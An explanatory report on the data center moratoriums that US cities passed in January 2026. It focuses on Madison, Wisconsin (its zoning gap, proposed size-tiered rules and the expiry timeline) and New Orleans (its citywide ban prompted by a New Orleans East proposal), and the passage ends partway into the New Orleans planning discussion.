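# The data center moratoriums passed by US cities and towns in January 2026

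## Data centers, zoning and what a moratorium stops

In January 2026, several US local governments, the largest of which were New Orleans and Madison, Wisconsin, passed moratoriums on new data centers lasting 90 days to a year. A moratorium is a temporary legal stop on accepting or approving applications for one kind of development. Most of the officials said their zoning codes had no rules for data centers and they wanted time to write some. Zoning codes are the local laws that set which uses of land are allowed in which districts and on what conditions. The officials also cited concerns about electricity, water and noise. Kansas City, Missouri, voted the same month to end the automatic approval of data centers but did not pass a moratorium.

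### From server room to hyperscale campus

A data center is a room or building that houses computer servers and their storage, network, power and cooling equipment. *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a range from closets to groups of buildings. These facilities have very different effects on their neighbors.

Enterprise data centers, which one organization runs for its own needs, are among the smallest. They typically belong to banks or insurers and are usually inside an office building or on a corporate campus, according to *Data Centers in Virginia*, a report by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission. New Orleans City Hall had one on its third floor until after Hurricane Ida. The planner Nichols (2025), in *The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that enterprise centers usually cover about 5,000 to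 50,000 square feet, though a server room can be far smaller. Their electrical demand is modest. A consultant quoted in Data Center World's *The Enterprise Data Center Squeeze* said that such users might add "a quarter meg, 1 meg, or 5 megs" at a time, where a "meg" is a megawatt (MW), or one million watts.

The owner of a colocation center supplies the building, power, cooling and security, and the tenants, often 20 or more, bring their own machines. Nichols puts these facilities at 50,000 to 600,000 square feet, with many around 150,000. Nichols also reports that real projects need 5,000 to 12,000 square feet of building for each megawatt of computing equipment, so a 150,000-square-foot center would hold roughly 12 to 30 MW. *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives a similar range of 10 to 25 MW for a conventional data center. Some colocation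 centers are much smaller and easy to miss. Planners in New Orleans found four listed downtown, all in ordinary multistory office buildings, one of them on a tenth floor.

Hyperscale data centers are the kind that draw crowds to council meetings. Companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build or lease them for cloud computing and AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, industry analysts define a hyperscale data center as one with at least 5,000 servers, at least 10,000 square feet and a power rating above 100 MW, enough electricity for about 80,000 households. The floor-area threshold is almost useless, since at Nichols's ratio 100 MW of equipment would fill at least half a million square feet. The campus proposed in Saline Township, Michigan, was designed for 1.65 million square feet, according to MSU Extension's *Data Center Resources*, and would need 1,400 MW,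 according to the University of Michigan's guide *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026).

Those two numbers work out to about 1,200 square feet per megawatt, more than four times as dense as the tightest projects in Nichols's range. The 1,400 MW presumably includes cooling, which Nichols's ratio leaves out, but that explains only part of the difference. Floor area is therefore a poor guide to how much electricity a building will use, yet many local rules set their thresholds in square feet. Madison's pause applies above 10,000 square feet. A building of that size would hold one or two megawatts of equipment at Nichols's ratio, but could draw more than eight at the density of the Saline Township design. Lawton, Oklahoma, sets its threshold in megawatts instead. A data center below 2 MW needs no special approval in the city's industrial districts, provided the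 electric utility confirms in writing that it can supply the load.

### How a zoning code handles a proposed building

A zoning code consists of a map and a text. The map divides the city into districts, typically residential, commercial and industrial, each with subcategories (Smart Growth America, *Data centers are here and more are coming*). The text lists the uses allowed in each district and sets standards for things like building height, distance from the property line and landscaping.

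When a developer proposes a server hall in a light-industrial district, city staff first check whether the zoning code allows that use by right. If it does, they compare the plans with the written standards and approve the project if it meets them, without a hearing or a vote by elected officials. Developers like this route because it is quick and predictable. Its drawback, Nichols points out, is that a campus drawing 100 MW can go through the same process as a warehouse, and the neighbors may not hear of it until construction starts.

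The code may instead require a special use permit, which some cities call a conditional use. After a public hearing on each project, a board or the council can refuse it or attach conditions. The National League of Cities' *Community Strategies to Address Data Center Development and Operation* (2025) reports that Harrisonburg, Virginia, switched from by-right approval to special use permits for data centers in its industrial zones. Fairfax County, also in Virginia, allows data centers by right in some districts but requires a special review above 40,000 square feet in commercial areas and 80,000 in industrial ones.

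If the code allows data centers in some districts but not in the one where the lot lies, the developer can ask for a rezoning, which changes the zoning map for that land. *Data Centers*, a guide from Oakland County, Michigan, describes the usual process, in which the planning commission reviews the request, holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, and the elected council or township board then decides. A text amendment follows a similar process but changes the wording of the code, so it applies to every property in the districts concerned. A city needs a text amendment to define data centers or to cap their noise at the property line.

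Nichols would rather cities write measurable standards of that sort than send every project to a hearing. Nichols thinks case-by-case permits add delay and uncertainty, and partly duplicate the reviews that utilities already do before agreeing to supply power and water. But standards take months to draft, and a developer can file an application in the meantime.

### When the code has no entry for data centers

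According to the National League of Cities, a common problem is that older zoning codes do not explicitly address data centers. Sterling Heights, Michigan, which adopted a pause in February 2026, had zoning from 1978. When a code does not name a proposed use, staff have to decide how to handle the application.

Staff can fit a data center into an existing zoning category. Nichols mentions warehousing, light industry and public utilities as the usual candidates, and Smart Growth America reports that most local governments have treated data centers as industrial. Telecommunications is another option, because modern data centers descend from the "telecom hotels" of the late 1990s and, before those, from automated telephone exchanges, as Morley (2022) recounts in *Zoning for Data Centers and Cryptocurrency Mining*. The category staff choose determines which rules apply. If the code allows warehouses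 by right, a data center classified as a warehouse is also allowed by right, under standards written for storing and moving goods. In Michigan, a developer or a neighbor may ask the local zoning board of appeals to interpret the code, though Oakland County notes that this is uncommon.

Alternatively, staff can treat a use that the code does not list as prohibited, as they did in New Orleans. A developer had asked for a zoning change in New Orleans East to build offices that would serve as a data center. The city's permitting department decided that the zoning ordinance listed no such use and that the council would have to amend the text first, according to the New Orleans City Planning Commission's *City Planning Commission Staff Report* (2026).

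This difference affects how much a moratorium changes. Where staff would class a data center as a warehouse allowed by right, a moratorium may be the only thing preventing an applicant from getting a building permit. Where staff already read the code as prohibiting data centers, a project needs a council vote anyway. There, a moratorium mostly spares the council from deciding on one developer's request before it has a general policy. It also prevents a later developer from getting around the prohibition by describing a data center as an office in the application.

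### What a moratorium freezes and what it leaves alone

A large building needs several approvals, roughly in this order. The land may need a rezoning, and the use may need a special permit. Many cities then issue a zoning certificate, in which staff confirm that the plans comply with the code. A land disturbance permit lets the contractor clear and grade the site, and a building permit lets construction begin. Finally, the owner needs a certificate of occupancy to open the finished building, and the company that will operate it often needs a business license.

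A moratorium can interrupt this sequence at one step or at every step. DeKalb County, in metropolitan Atlanta, adopted a broad 100-day pause in the summer of 2025. Its resolution, which Columbia Law School quotes in *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*, covered everything from rezonings to business licenses and occupancy certificates. It barred officials from accepting, granting or denying applications, so developers caught by the pause did not even get a refusal they could appeal. Ypsilanti, Michigan, stopped only the issuing of permits, for 60 days, in March 2026.

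A moratorium can do more harm to someone who has already spent money if it blocks a later step in the approval process. A freeze on occupancy certificates, as worded, could apply to a building that is already standing. Developers in that position may have vested rights, which protect a project that has reached a certain stage from rules adopted afterward, and many moratoriums exempt applications already on file.

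Existing data centers can keep operating. DeKalb County's resolution expressly protected any center operating lawfully when the county adopted it. Most pauses also exempt accessory uses, which only serve the main purpose of a property, such as a law firm's server room. Madison's planning director told the council that the city would still allow data centers that support an existing business or a laboratory, as Government Technology reported in *Madison, Wis., Joins Other Local Govts. in Data Center Pause*. New Orleans exempted accessory server rooms of less than 2,000 square feet. Without such an exemption, a ban on "data centers" could stop a hospital from replacing its computer room.

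A zoning pause does not bind the electric company either. In New Orleans, the utility, Entergy, decides whether it can serve a large new customer, and the city's permitting department mostly just checks for a letter from Entergy confirming that it can. State agencies often have their own authority over power lines and substations. A developer can therefore keep buying land and negotiating for power while the city drafts its rules. The developer can also build outside the city limits. The City of Saline paused data centers in January 2026, but the 1,400 MW campus is in neighboring Saline Township, which has its own government.

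Most moratoriums last from 45 days to a year, according to Morton (2026) in *The Rack Report*, a law firm's newsletter for the industry. During that time planners study the subject and draft a zoning text amendment, the planning commission holds its hearing, and the council votes. The moratorium ends when the new rules take effect or when its term runs out, unless the council extends it. Extensions are common, so the first deadline may not hold. DeKalb County had a moratorium in force in July 2026, more than a year after it adopted its 100-day moratorium.

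Even a short moratorium can end a project, because data center companies want to build quickly. Howell Township, Michigan, adopted a six-month moratorium in November 2025 while a developer was seeking to rezone more than 1,000 acres for a campus linked to Meta. The developer withdrew in December. In *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026), the Citizens Research Council of Michigan treats the case as an example of a moratorium working as a deterrent. That is plausible, although the rezoning was already in dispute and might have failed without a moratorium.

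### Why proposals had multiplied, and who paused first

The main cause was AI, because companies need large clusters of specialized chips to train AI models and run them for users. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA, in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, expected that spending to rise another 75 percent in 2026. The buildings also grew. JLARC found that the power needed by a typical data center had risen from a few megawatts to more than 100.

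Developers were also choosing more rural sites. Wiseman (2026), an overview from Penn State's energy law center, cites Pew Research Center estimates that more than 1,500 data centers were in development in April 2026, compared with about 3,000 in operation. Of the existing centers, 87 percent were in urban areas, while 67 percent of the planned ones were in rural areas. Developers look for a large site near a high-capacity transmission line and a fiber-optic cable, with water if the cooling system needs it, and they favor places that offer tax breaks. Many townships that had never received an application met these criteria.

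State tax incentives had helped bring in the applications that local planning staff had to handle. In December 2024 Michigan exempted large data centers from its sales and use taxes, and the Citizens Research Council credits that law with setting off the state's run of hyperscale proposals. Georgia offers tax incentives too. Such exemptions are worth a lot to data center companies because they replace their computers every few years. Virginia's exemption saved them $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to JLARC.

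The first pauses followed within months. In Georgia, Douglas County adopted a 90-day pause in March 2025 and Coweta County a 180-day pause in May. Clarke County, Iowa, adopted one in June that was to last until the county supervisors passed regulations, made the ban permanent or changed their minds. Clark Township, Michigan, adopted a one-year pause that month after a dispute over noise from a bitcoin mine in a nearby township, according to the tracker *Michigan Moratoria* (2026). St. Charles, Missouri, stopped data center projects for a year in August, and Prince George's County, Maryland, stopped them for six months in September. On October 14, Manchester Township, Michigan, adopted a pause that was to last two years or until the township adopted regulations, whichever came first.

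Some of these measures later became bans. By August 2026, the National League of Cities listed St. Charles as one of three local governments with permanent bans, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Groton, Connecticut, began with a one-year pause on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500. In *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, the AI Now Institute, which advocates moratoriums, presents Groton as a strong example for other towns. A developer would see the same history as a warning that a temporary pause can lead to a ban.

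The votes of January 2026 were these:

- **January 7:** Northville, Michigan, pauses data centers for 12 months.
- **January 12:** Saline, Michigan, pauses them for 12 months.
- **January 28:** New Orleans prohibits new data centers citywide for a year while it studies permanent rules.
- **January:** Madison, Wisconsin, pauses data centers larger than 10,000 square feet for a year.
- **January:** Roswell, Georgia, adopts a temporary pause.
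- **January:** Griffin, Georgia, adopts a temporary pause.
- **January:** Oneida Township, Michigan, adopts a temporary pause.
- **January:** Solon Township, Michigan, adopts a temporary pause.
- **January:** Kansas City, Missouri, ends by-right approval without a pause.

Saginaw, Pontiac and Grand Blanc Township, all in Michigan, also adopted pauses of six months to a year that January, and Harvey County, Kansas, voted on January 13 for one that runs through the end of 2028. Many of these governments were responding to what was happening nearby. According to the Michigan tracker, Northville, Saline, Saginaw and Grand Blanc Township had no data center applications pending when they voted.

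## Madison, Wisconsin, pauses large data centers for a year

Madison's Common Council voted unanimously on January 13, 2026, to stop approving large data centers for up to a year. The city had no data center applications on file at the time. Mayor Satya Rhodes-Conway and ten council members had proposed the pause in December. It was the first of its kind in the state, according to *Madison moves to enact one year moratorium on data center construction*, an article in the local newspaper Isthmus.

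The ordinance, file 91135 in the city's legislative records, covers data centers and telecommunications centers that have more than 10,000 square feet of floor area and are the principal use of the property. Staff enforce it by withholding the zoning certificate, which the city requires before it issues a building permit or a certificate of occupancy.

The pause affects only applications that arrive after its effective date, according to a co-sponsoring alder in the City of Madison's *Proposal to Establish a Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers in Madison*. The tracker *Wisconsin Moratoria* (2026) gives that date as January 24, 2026. The pause expires on January 24, 2027, or sooner if new data center rules take effect first.

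### An outdated category and no applicants

Madison's zoning code does not define data centers. The City of Madison's *Temporary Data Center Moratorium and Proposed Restrictions* (2026) states that staff have historically treated them as "telecommunications centers." They do not seem to have done so consistently, since Isthmus reported that existing data centers had been approved under a mix of uses, some commercial and some accessory. Meagan Tuttle, the city's planning director, told the Plan Commission that the telecommunications rules "do not reflect the current industry," according to In Business Madison's *Madison passes one-year moratorium on data center projects*.

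The old category has few limits. The city warns that without new rules, a developer could put almost any type of data center in areas where businesses operate. Unlike New Orleans, Madison had a route to approval that developers could have used before the moratorium closed it.

Nobody had yet tried to use it, but developers were looking nearby. In November 2025 the data center company QTS was proposing a project in the town of Vienna, in the same county as Madison, that depended on the village of DeForest annexing the land. The annexation plan is no longer going ahead. Tuttle confirmed to Isthmus in March 2026 that Madison had heard from Cloverleaf, a start-up that brokered the land and utility deals for Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant and Vantage's in Port Washington. Cloverleaf was interested in Madison's far east side. The contact may have come after the vote, but it suggests that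 the council's worry was realistic.

The east side is also where city staff would expect a hyperscale project. Tuttle said at a public meeting in June that the east side had more high-capacity utility service, according to In Business Madison's *Regulating data centers is front and center in Madison* (2026). Tuttle knew of no single property large enough, so a developer would have to assemble several.

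One of Mayor Rhodes-Conway's main concerns was how little land the city has, but the mayor did not oppose all future data centers, according to Construction Owners' *Madison moves toward one year data center pause*. The co-sponsoring alder acknowledged that a handful of data centers were already operating in Madison "apparently without issue" and that such buildings bring jobs and property tax revenue. But the size and number of proposals elsewhere in Wisconsin had changed, and the alder wanted to protect the city's long-term plans for housing and neighborhoods.

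The council meeting also covered noise, water pollution, energy use, air quality and the strain on existing infrastructure, according to The Badger Herald, a student newspaper. A power engineer who spoke thought people were worrying too much about water and too little about who would pay for upgrades to the grid. Alder John Guequierre assumed Madison would have data centers and wanted time to decide which ones. Alder Joann Pritchett said that "delay sometimes is preferrable to error," Government Technology reported.

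### What planners did with the year

Madison had never given data centers a category of their own, so planners had to identify the existing ones by combining data from a city program on energy use in buildings with maps from outside companies. They found about ten properties. The data center is the principal use on three of them, all smaller than 10,000 square feet. On the other seven, it serves another principal use. Four of those seven are also under 10,000 square feet, and the remaining three are under 50,000. The city has received no complaints about any of the ten.

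The moratorium would not have stopped any of these data centers, because the three stand-alone ones are too small and the others are accessory uses. Madison did not yet have the kind of data center the council had paused, so staff could not learn much about its effects from local experience. They consulted other municipalities and outside experts instead.

Staff held the first public meeting online on June 3, before they had any proposals to present. They presented to two city bodies later that month and brought a draft framework to the Plan Commission on September 29. In October they took the draft to the Sustainable Madison Committee, the Business and Economic Resources Committee and a second public meeting.

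The draft would have allowed data centers of up to 100,000 square feet. Those larger than 50,000 square feet would have been limited to industrial districts and kept 300 feet from residential areas. After the autumn meetings, staff cut the maximum to 75,000 square feet and widened the residential buffer to 500 feet. They also added a 300-foot buffer between the largest centers and other nonindustrial areas.

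### The proposed rules, by size

The resulting ordinance went to the Common Council on November 24, 2026, with the mayor and Alder Derek Field as sponsors. It sorts data centers by floor area:

| Floor area (square feet) | Where the city would allow them | Distance and noise rules |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | Mixed-use, commercial, downtown, urban and Traditional Employment districts | The general noise ordinance |
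| 10,000 to 50,000 | Other employment districts and campus institutional districts | 1,000 feet from any other data center over 10,000 square feet; noise mitigation plan |
| 50,000 to 75,000 | Industrial-Limited, Industrial-General and Airport districts | As above, plus 500 feet from residential areas and 300 feet from other nonindustrial areas |
| Over 75,000 | Nowhere | |

Data centers of any size are not allowed in residential districts. In most of the city, they also could not occupy the ground floor of a building, because the city wants that space for better uses.

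The 75,000-square-foot limit applies to each zoning lot and has no exceptions, according to The Madison Focal's *Madison Proposes Ban on Hyperscale Data Centers as Moratorium Nears End* (2026). The 1,000-foot separation is there to prevent developers from getting around the limit by buying several lots and putting a building on each. A campus as large as the one in Saline Township, Michigan, would need 22 buildings of the maximum size, each at least 1,000 feet from the next.

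Madison's new rules would put the middle band mostly in employment districts. Zoneomics' *Employment Districts*, a copy of that part of the city's code, lists job creation among those districts' purposes, yet data centers employ few people once construction ends. The city probably chose these districts because its three largest existing data centers are already in them or in planned developments, and it says the new rules would permit every data center it has now. The city's summary lists industrial districts only for the largest centers, but they presumably accept smaller ones too, since one of the small stand-alone centers is on Industrial-Limited land.

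### A 60,000-square-foot project

During the moratorium, a company that wants to build a one-story, 60,000-square-foot data center and rent space in it to other businesses cannot get a zoning certificate anywhere in Madison, because the building would be a principal use and larger than 10,000 square feet. At the ratio that the planner Nichols reports, a building of that size would hold 5 to 12 MW of computing equipment. Under the proposed ordinance, whether the company could get a certificate would depend on the site.

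The building is 15,000 square feet under the size cap, though the owner could never add more than that on the same lot. The district rule is much harder to satisfy because it limits the project to the two industrial districts and the Airport district. This excludes downtown, commercial streets and suburban office parks.

The buffers then rule out some of that land. A one-story building of this size is about 245 feet on a side. If the city measures from the walls, the building and the 300 feet around it cover almost 15 acres, none of which could be in the nonindustrial districts that the rule protects. With housing on every side, the 500-foot buffer would raise the figure to about 31 acres. The company would not have to own all this land, but it could no longer build in a small industrial pocket inside a neighborhood. The September draft required only 300 feet between the same building and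 residential areas, and no distance from a shopping street.

The company also cannot build within 1,000 feet of an existing data center larger than 10,000 square feet. Once built, its own data center would block others of that size within the same distance, so the first company to build in a small industrial area could shut out its competitors.

The ground-floor rule presumably does not apply in industrial districts, because a freestanding data center would need to use its ground floor. The rule would matter much more in most other parts of the city. A company that settled for a downtown office building, for example, would have to put its data center on the upper floors and keep it within 10,000 square feet.

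Finally, before it starts building, the company must submit a noise mitigation plan showing it can comply with the city's noise ordinances. It must also put solid walls around its mechanical equipment and emergency generators. The project could go ahead once the company met all these requirements. No site in Madison would work for an 80,000-square-foot data center.

None of these tests concerns electricity, which Wisconsin cities have no authority to regulate. If the company packed its equipment as densely as in the Saline Township design, the same 60,000 square feet would draw about 50 MW. City staff believe the size and location limits will restrict the amount of mechanical equipment enough that a data center would be no louder than buildings of similar size already in Madison. This is plausible for a conventional center, but a denser one needs more cooling for the same floor area, which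 could make it louder. To control that noise, the city would rely on the noise plan and on the higher fines for noise violations that it has proposed in a separate ordinance.

### Thirteen days in January

The Plan Commission heard public comment on the ordinance on November 30. After two other committees review it, the commission will vote on a recommendation on January 11, 2027. The Common Council will then have 13 days to vote before the moratorium expires on January 24.

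This is later than the city had planned. In June, Deputy Mayor Christie Baumel expected a draft code in September and a final council vote "probably in December." The margin may also be shorter than 13 days, because the moratorium took effect 11 days after the council passed it. If the new ordinance has the same delay, the council would have to pass it by January 13, two days after the Plan Commission's vote.

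If the pause lapses before the city adopts new rules, the old code applies again, including its telecommunications category. A developer who filed an application in the gap could try to claim vested rights under the old rules. Even a gap of a few days would be a risk, because at least one developer, Cloverleaf, has already shown interest in the city.

The council can guard against this by extending the moratorium. The city says it may approve a short extension to complete specific objectives, but may not use the moratorium to block development indefinitely or to wait for the state to write rules. State law limits how Wisconsin cities use moratoriums. A finished draft is already in committee, so a few more weeks should be fairly easy to justify.

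### Too long for business, too loose for others

David Aguayo, who spoke for the Greater Madison Chamber of Commerce at the January meeting, warned that a year was too long and would affect the city's technology environment. Alder Tag Evers replied that "this is not an attempt to shut out this industry" and that the city needed the knowledge to give sound advice. The November proposal, if the council adopts it, would permanently shut out hyperscale companies but not conventional data centers.

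April Kigeya, a former member of the Dane County Board, agreed with keeping hyperscale campuses out but objected to data centers of the next size down. In Madison365's *We Should Dream Bigger Than Data Centers for Our Communities* (2026), Kigeya argued that the draft's requirement for walls and noise plans amounted to an admission that these buildings would be loud, and that the people who would live beside them should therefore have a say before the city decided where they could go. Kigeya feared that the north, east and south sides would bear the burden.

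Kigeya's piece appeared on October 26, when the draft still allowed buildings of 100,000 square feet. The city's later changes address part of the complaint by lowering the maximum building size and moving the largest buildings farther from homes. They do less about fairness between neighborhoods, because the largest data centers would still go in the neighborhoods with industrial land.

Amy Barrilleaux of the advocacy group Clean Wisconsin said Madison's rules could help nearby residents but that power plants, water use and utility bills were problems for the whole state. Clean Wisconsin wants a statewide pause. Mayor Rhodes-Conway said the city was using the authority it had, and she also urged state lawmakers to pass data center regulation that would give local governments more tools.

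City officials have turned down some other ideas on legal grounds. They say the zoning code cannot distinguish a data center for AI or surveillance from one that stores a company's files, so the council cannot ban only the first kind. They also said at the June meeting that the city cannot make zoning approval depend on a community benefits agreement, in which a developer promises things like local jobs. The city can bargain for such promises when a developer wants a subsidy or an annexation.

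### Dane County's 18-month pause

Madison's moratorium applies only within the city limits. Much of the open land outside the city is in towns, and most towns in Dane County use the county's zoning. Patrick Miles, who chairs the county board, wanted a countywide moratorium in the fall of 2025 but dropped the idea when county lawyers advised that state law prohibited it. After Manitowoc County passed one in April 2026, Miles asked the lawyers to review its wording, and they concluded that it avoided the prohibition.

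The Dane County board approved its own moratorium on June 4 (Dane County, 2026). For 18 months, the county will not accept applications or grant zoning permits for hyperscale data centers. The resolution first covered data centers of every size, but a committee narrowed it. The county defines hyperscale using the industry thresholds of 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, but sets no threshold for power. The 60,000-square-foot project would fall under the county's pause only if it held 5,000 servers, whereas its floor area alone is enough to fall under Madison's.

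The county's pause does not apply to cities, villages, or the six towns that have left county zoning to write their own rules. It also stops applying to town land that a city or village annexes, and the QTS plan in Vienna depended on such an annexation. Land annexed by Madison would come under Madison's rules, but some villages may have no rules to apply. Miles has encouraged those governments to adopt their own pauses.

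One argument for a 12-month pause in Madison was that the city could learn from the county's new advisory committee on data centers. That committee first met in February 2026, and Miles now expects it to finish in May 2027, four months after Madison's pause ends. Madison will probably have to settle its rules without the committee's conclusions, and the county may borrow from Madison's rules instead.

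Other Wisconsin cities followed later in the year. Sheboygan's council passed a 12-month pause in July, and the sponsor said Dane County had inspired it (The Business News, *‘Purely a proactive approach’*, 2026). Milwaukee's council unanimously approved a moratorium on October 13 (Jannene, *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

### Wisconsin voters turn against data centers

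Madison's council voted during a sharp change in public opinion. In October 2025, 55 percent of Wisconsin's registered voters thought the costs of the state's large data centers outweighed the benefits. By February 2026, after the vote, the figure was 70 percent. Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette Law School Poll, called this one of the most sudden changes in the poll's 14 years, according to Marquette Today's *Insight from the Marquette Law School Poll goes beyond election contests* (2026).

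Opposition kept growing and reached 78 percent in August, according to the Marquette Law School Poll's *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026). The survey covered 891 registered voters and had a margin of error of 4 points. The October question had mentioned that Microsoft dropped a project because of community opposition, and the pollsters later changed the wording. Mentioning Microsoft's decision would more likely have raised opposition than lowered it, so the new wording probably does not explain the jump.

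In October the parties barely differed. By August, 94 percent of Democrats, 80 percent of independents and 64 percent of Republicans thought the costs were greater. Two-thirds of voters in the August survey, including 53 percent of Republicans, favored a statewide ban on data center construction for at least a year, similar to Madison's pause. But only 5 percent chose data centers as the issue that mattered most to them, while 43 percent chose inflation and the cost of living.

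## New Orleans stops data centers after a proposal in New Orleans East

A single project prompted the pause in New Orleans. MS Solar Grid Data, a company formed in early 2024, wanted to build a data center in New Orleans East, near Interstate 10 and Read Boulevard, on two plots zoned for single-family houses. In December 2025 the company held the neighborhood meeting that the city requires before a developer can apply for a zoning change. According to WTOP's *New Orleans City Council bans data centers for a year* (2026), the letter announcing the meeting described a "two-phase commercial technology data center" and said the company wanted commercial zoning for both plots.

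Residents could learn little else about the project. The company's website describes a plan to build solar-powered data centers, but the company had submitted nothing to the city, so nobody outside the company knew how much electricity or water this one would use. Dawn Hebert, president of a neighborhood advisory committee in the East, said the company did not answer calls. Audacy's *Moreno staunchly opposed to data center construction* reported that Mayor Helena Moreno opposed the project and said she had first heard of it from "a newspaper article."

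Shortly after the news broke, the City Council called a special meeting for January 28, 2026. Robert Rivers, the executive director of the City Planning Commission, told the members that the company had not filed an application. The members still voted 6-0 to stop new data centers throughout the city and said the ban would likely become permanent, according to the public radio station WWNO (2026).

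MS Solar Grid Data needed a rezoning and, because the zoning code did not list data centers, a text amendment. The council votes on both, so it could have stopped the project without a moratorium by refusing either. But a refusal would have come months later, after a round of hearings, and would have applied to only one site. The moratorium let the council answer residents right away, and it also applied to any other developer considering the city.

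### The two motions

JP Morrell, the council president, and Jason Hughes, whose district includes New Orleans East, sponsored two motions. In the first, M-26-62, the council told the City Planning Commission to hold a public hearing on changing the zoning ordinance. The commission was to define data centers, consider whether any zoning district should allow them, and suggest standards for things like density and soundproofing. The council counted server farms and cryptocurrency mines as data centers.

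Despite talk of a permanent ban, the motion's preamble leaves open the possibility that "some uses within the Data Center umbrella could be permitted" with suitable controls. Hughes told residents at the same meeting that he was "staunchly opposed" to the New Orleans East project, according to Axios' *New Orleans City Council moves toward data center ban* (2026). A council member could oppose that project and still accept a few racks of servers in a downtown office tower, but residents who heard the word "ban" may not have expected that distinction.

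The second motion, M-26-63, proposed the pause as an interim zoning district, a temporary restriction that New Orleans uses while it studies permanent rules. The district covers the whole city. After the vote, the New Orleans City Council (2026) announced that the city would not issue occupational licenses or other approvals for data centers while the restriction lasts.

New Orleans's moratorium, unlike Madison's, has no size threshold and exempts only small accessory server rooms. A company that wanted to rent 5,000 square feet downtown to house its customers' servers could not open in New Orleans, but Madison's moratorium would not apply to it.

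### When the pause took effect

Accounts give different dates for the pause. WTOP reported in January that a yearlong ban was taking effect immediately. *New Orleans council proposes ban on large data centers* (Mckendry, 2026) reports that the council adopted temporary citywide restrictions in August. Axios' *New Orleans to consider data centers' future within city*, published shortly before a planning vote in late August, gives mid-2027 as the moratorium's end.

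The accounts are compatible because the council created the pause in two steps. An interim zoning district amends the zoning ordinance, and the council cannot amend the ordinance until the City Planning Commission has made a recommendation. So in January the council asked the commission to consider the district and stopped approvals in the meantime. The commission scheduled a hearing on the district for March 24, according to its *City Planning Commission Public Hearing Notice* (2026). At the end of April, the tracker *Louisiana Moratoria* (2026) still listed the hold on permits as active and the proposed district as under review.

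The council considered the hold binding from the start. In a motion dated April 23, Morrell and Hughes wrote that the district "remains in place" and would prevent new data centers while the planners worked. The planning staff agreed in July that the restriction had been in effect since the January vote, but added that an ordinance "will begin the one-year moratorium." The council most likely adopted that ordinance on the August date Mckendry gives. A one-year moratorium starting then would end in August 2027, close to Axios's date.

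New Orleans has been closed to new data centers since January 28, 2026, but the end date is less certain. The New Orleans City Council's *Agenda Special Meeting of the City Council* (2026) measures the year "from the date of adoption of this Motion," which would end the pause on January 28, 2027. The planning staff clearly expected the ordinance to start a new one-year period, and if they are right the pause will last about a year and a half. Hughes told residents at the January meeting that interim zoning districts are limited to one year, but the city charter allows the council to extend them.

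### Whether a ban needs a definition

The main argument at the January meeting was over the first motion. "In order to ban data centers you have to define them," Morrell said. Morrell argued that developers would find loopholes without a definition, a problem the city had already had with short-term rentals, according to Audacy's *New Orleans City Council puts temporary pause on data centers*.

Some of the project's opponents thought that defining data centers would make them easier to approve. Osarumwense Adun, who had campaigned against the motions for days, told the council it was "paving a pathway" for a data center once the interim district ended. Others worried that a future council could use the new category to approve projects that this one would refuse. They also objected that the interim district allowed appeals, which a developer might use to build a data center during the pause.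 Morrell replied that city law requires an appeals process.

Adun had a good point about the existing code, because staff treated unlisted uses as prohibited, so a developer first had to persuade the council to add data centers to the list. A resident who wanted no data centers could reasonably prefer to leave the code unchanged.

But there were four data centers downtown despite the prohibition. Laura Bryan, one of the planners, said the staff had tried and failed to find out how much office space the data centers occupied. The New Orleans City Planning Commission describes MS Solar Grid Data's request as one for offices that would be used as a data center. Morrell was right that a written definition would be more reliable, because an unwritten ban works only if staff recognize data centers, and a future chief zoning official could read the code differently.

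That argument justifies only defining data centers. If the law allowed it, the council could have satisfied both Morrell and Adun by defining data centers and prohibiting them in every district. Instead it asked the planners where data centers might go, and in July they named most of the city's commercial, industrial and downtown districts. Adun's prediction was correct for small and medium-sized data centers, but the planners recommended a permanent ban on large ones.

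### Whose neighborhood, and whose jobs

Councilmember Lesli Harris argued on grounds of environmental justice, the idea that polluting or burdensome facilities too often end up near poor and minority residents. Most residents of New Orleans East are Black, and Harris said that data centers are "often placed in Black and Brown communities" and bring environmental, economic and public health harm. Robinson's petition, *Stop the data center development in New Orleans East*, called the project a question of "community justice" and asked the city to halt it until officials had consulted the whole community. It had 71 signatures at one count.

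Harris offered no figures in the council's announcement. The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana advocacy group, gave the planning staff an example from Memphis, where the AI company xAI used unpermitted gas turbines to power its Colossus data center. The Alliance said the turbines had dramatically increased pollution in nearby communities. The case shows the risk of a very large data center generating its own power from gas, but it is weaker evidence about the New Orleans East project, whose size was unknown and whose developer was promising solar power.

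The complaint about the site is easier to assess. The company wanted to put a commercial data center on land zoned for houses, and Hebert said a residential neighborhood adjoined the property. Residents expected noise, light pollution and lower property values, and few of their objections depended on the project's exact size. They did at least hear about the plan before the company applied for anything, because the city required the December meeting.

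The project also had supporters, who said the council had voted against jobs, prosperity and the future, according to WRNO's *New Orleans City Council Bans Development Of Data Centers* (2026). It would probably have created few permanent jobs, since even Meta expects only 500 at its enormous data center in Richland Parish, in northern Louisiana. The Alliance writes that the state's data center incentives require at least 50 jobs, so a project much smaller than Meta's might not qualify.

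New Orleans may have lost a few jobs to another parish, where MS Solar Grid Data said it would build instead. The company should find a site easily, since the state government has courted the industry. The budget for Meta's project in the state has grown from $10 billion to $27 billion, Amazon has announced three campuses in Caddo and Bossier parishes, and Hut 8 is building one in West Feliciana.

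The city government also depends on data centers elsewhere. After Hurricane Ida, it hired DartPoints to store its data, which is now in Baton Rouge with a backup in Shreveport. This reliance makes a total ban harder to defend on principle, though it does not oblige New Orleans to accept a data center beside a residential neighborhood.

### The planning staff's four sizes

In January the planning commission expected to make recommendations in about two months. Members of the public spoke against allowing data centers at the commission's March 24 hearing, and several people emailed to ask for a complete ban. The commission put off a decision, and in April the council gave it six more months.

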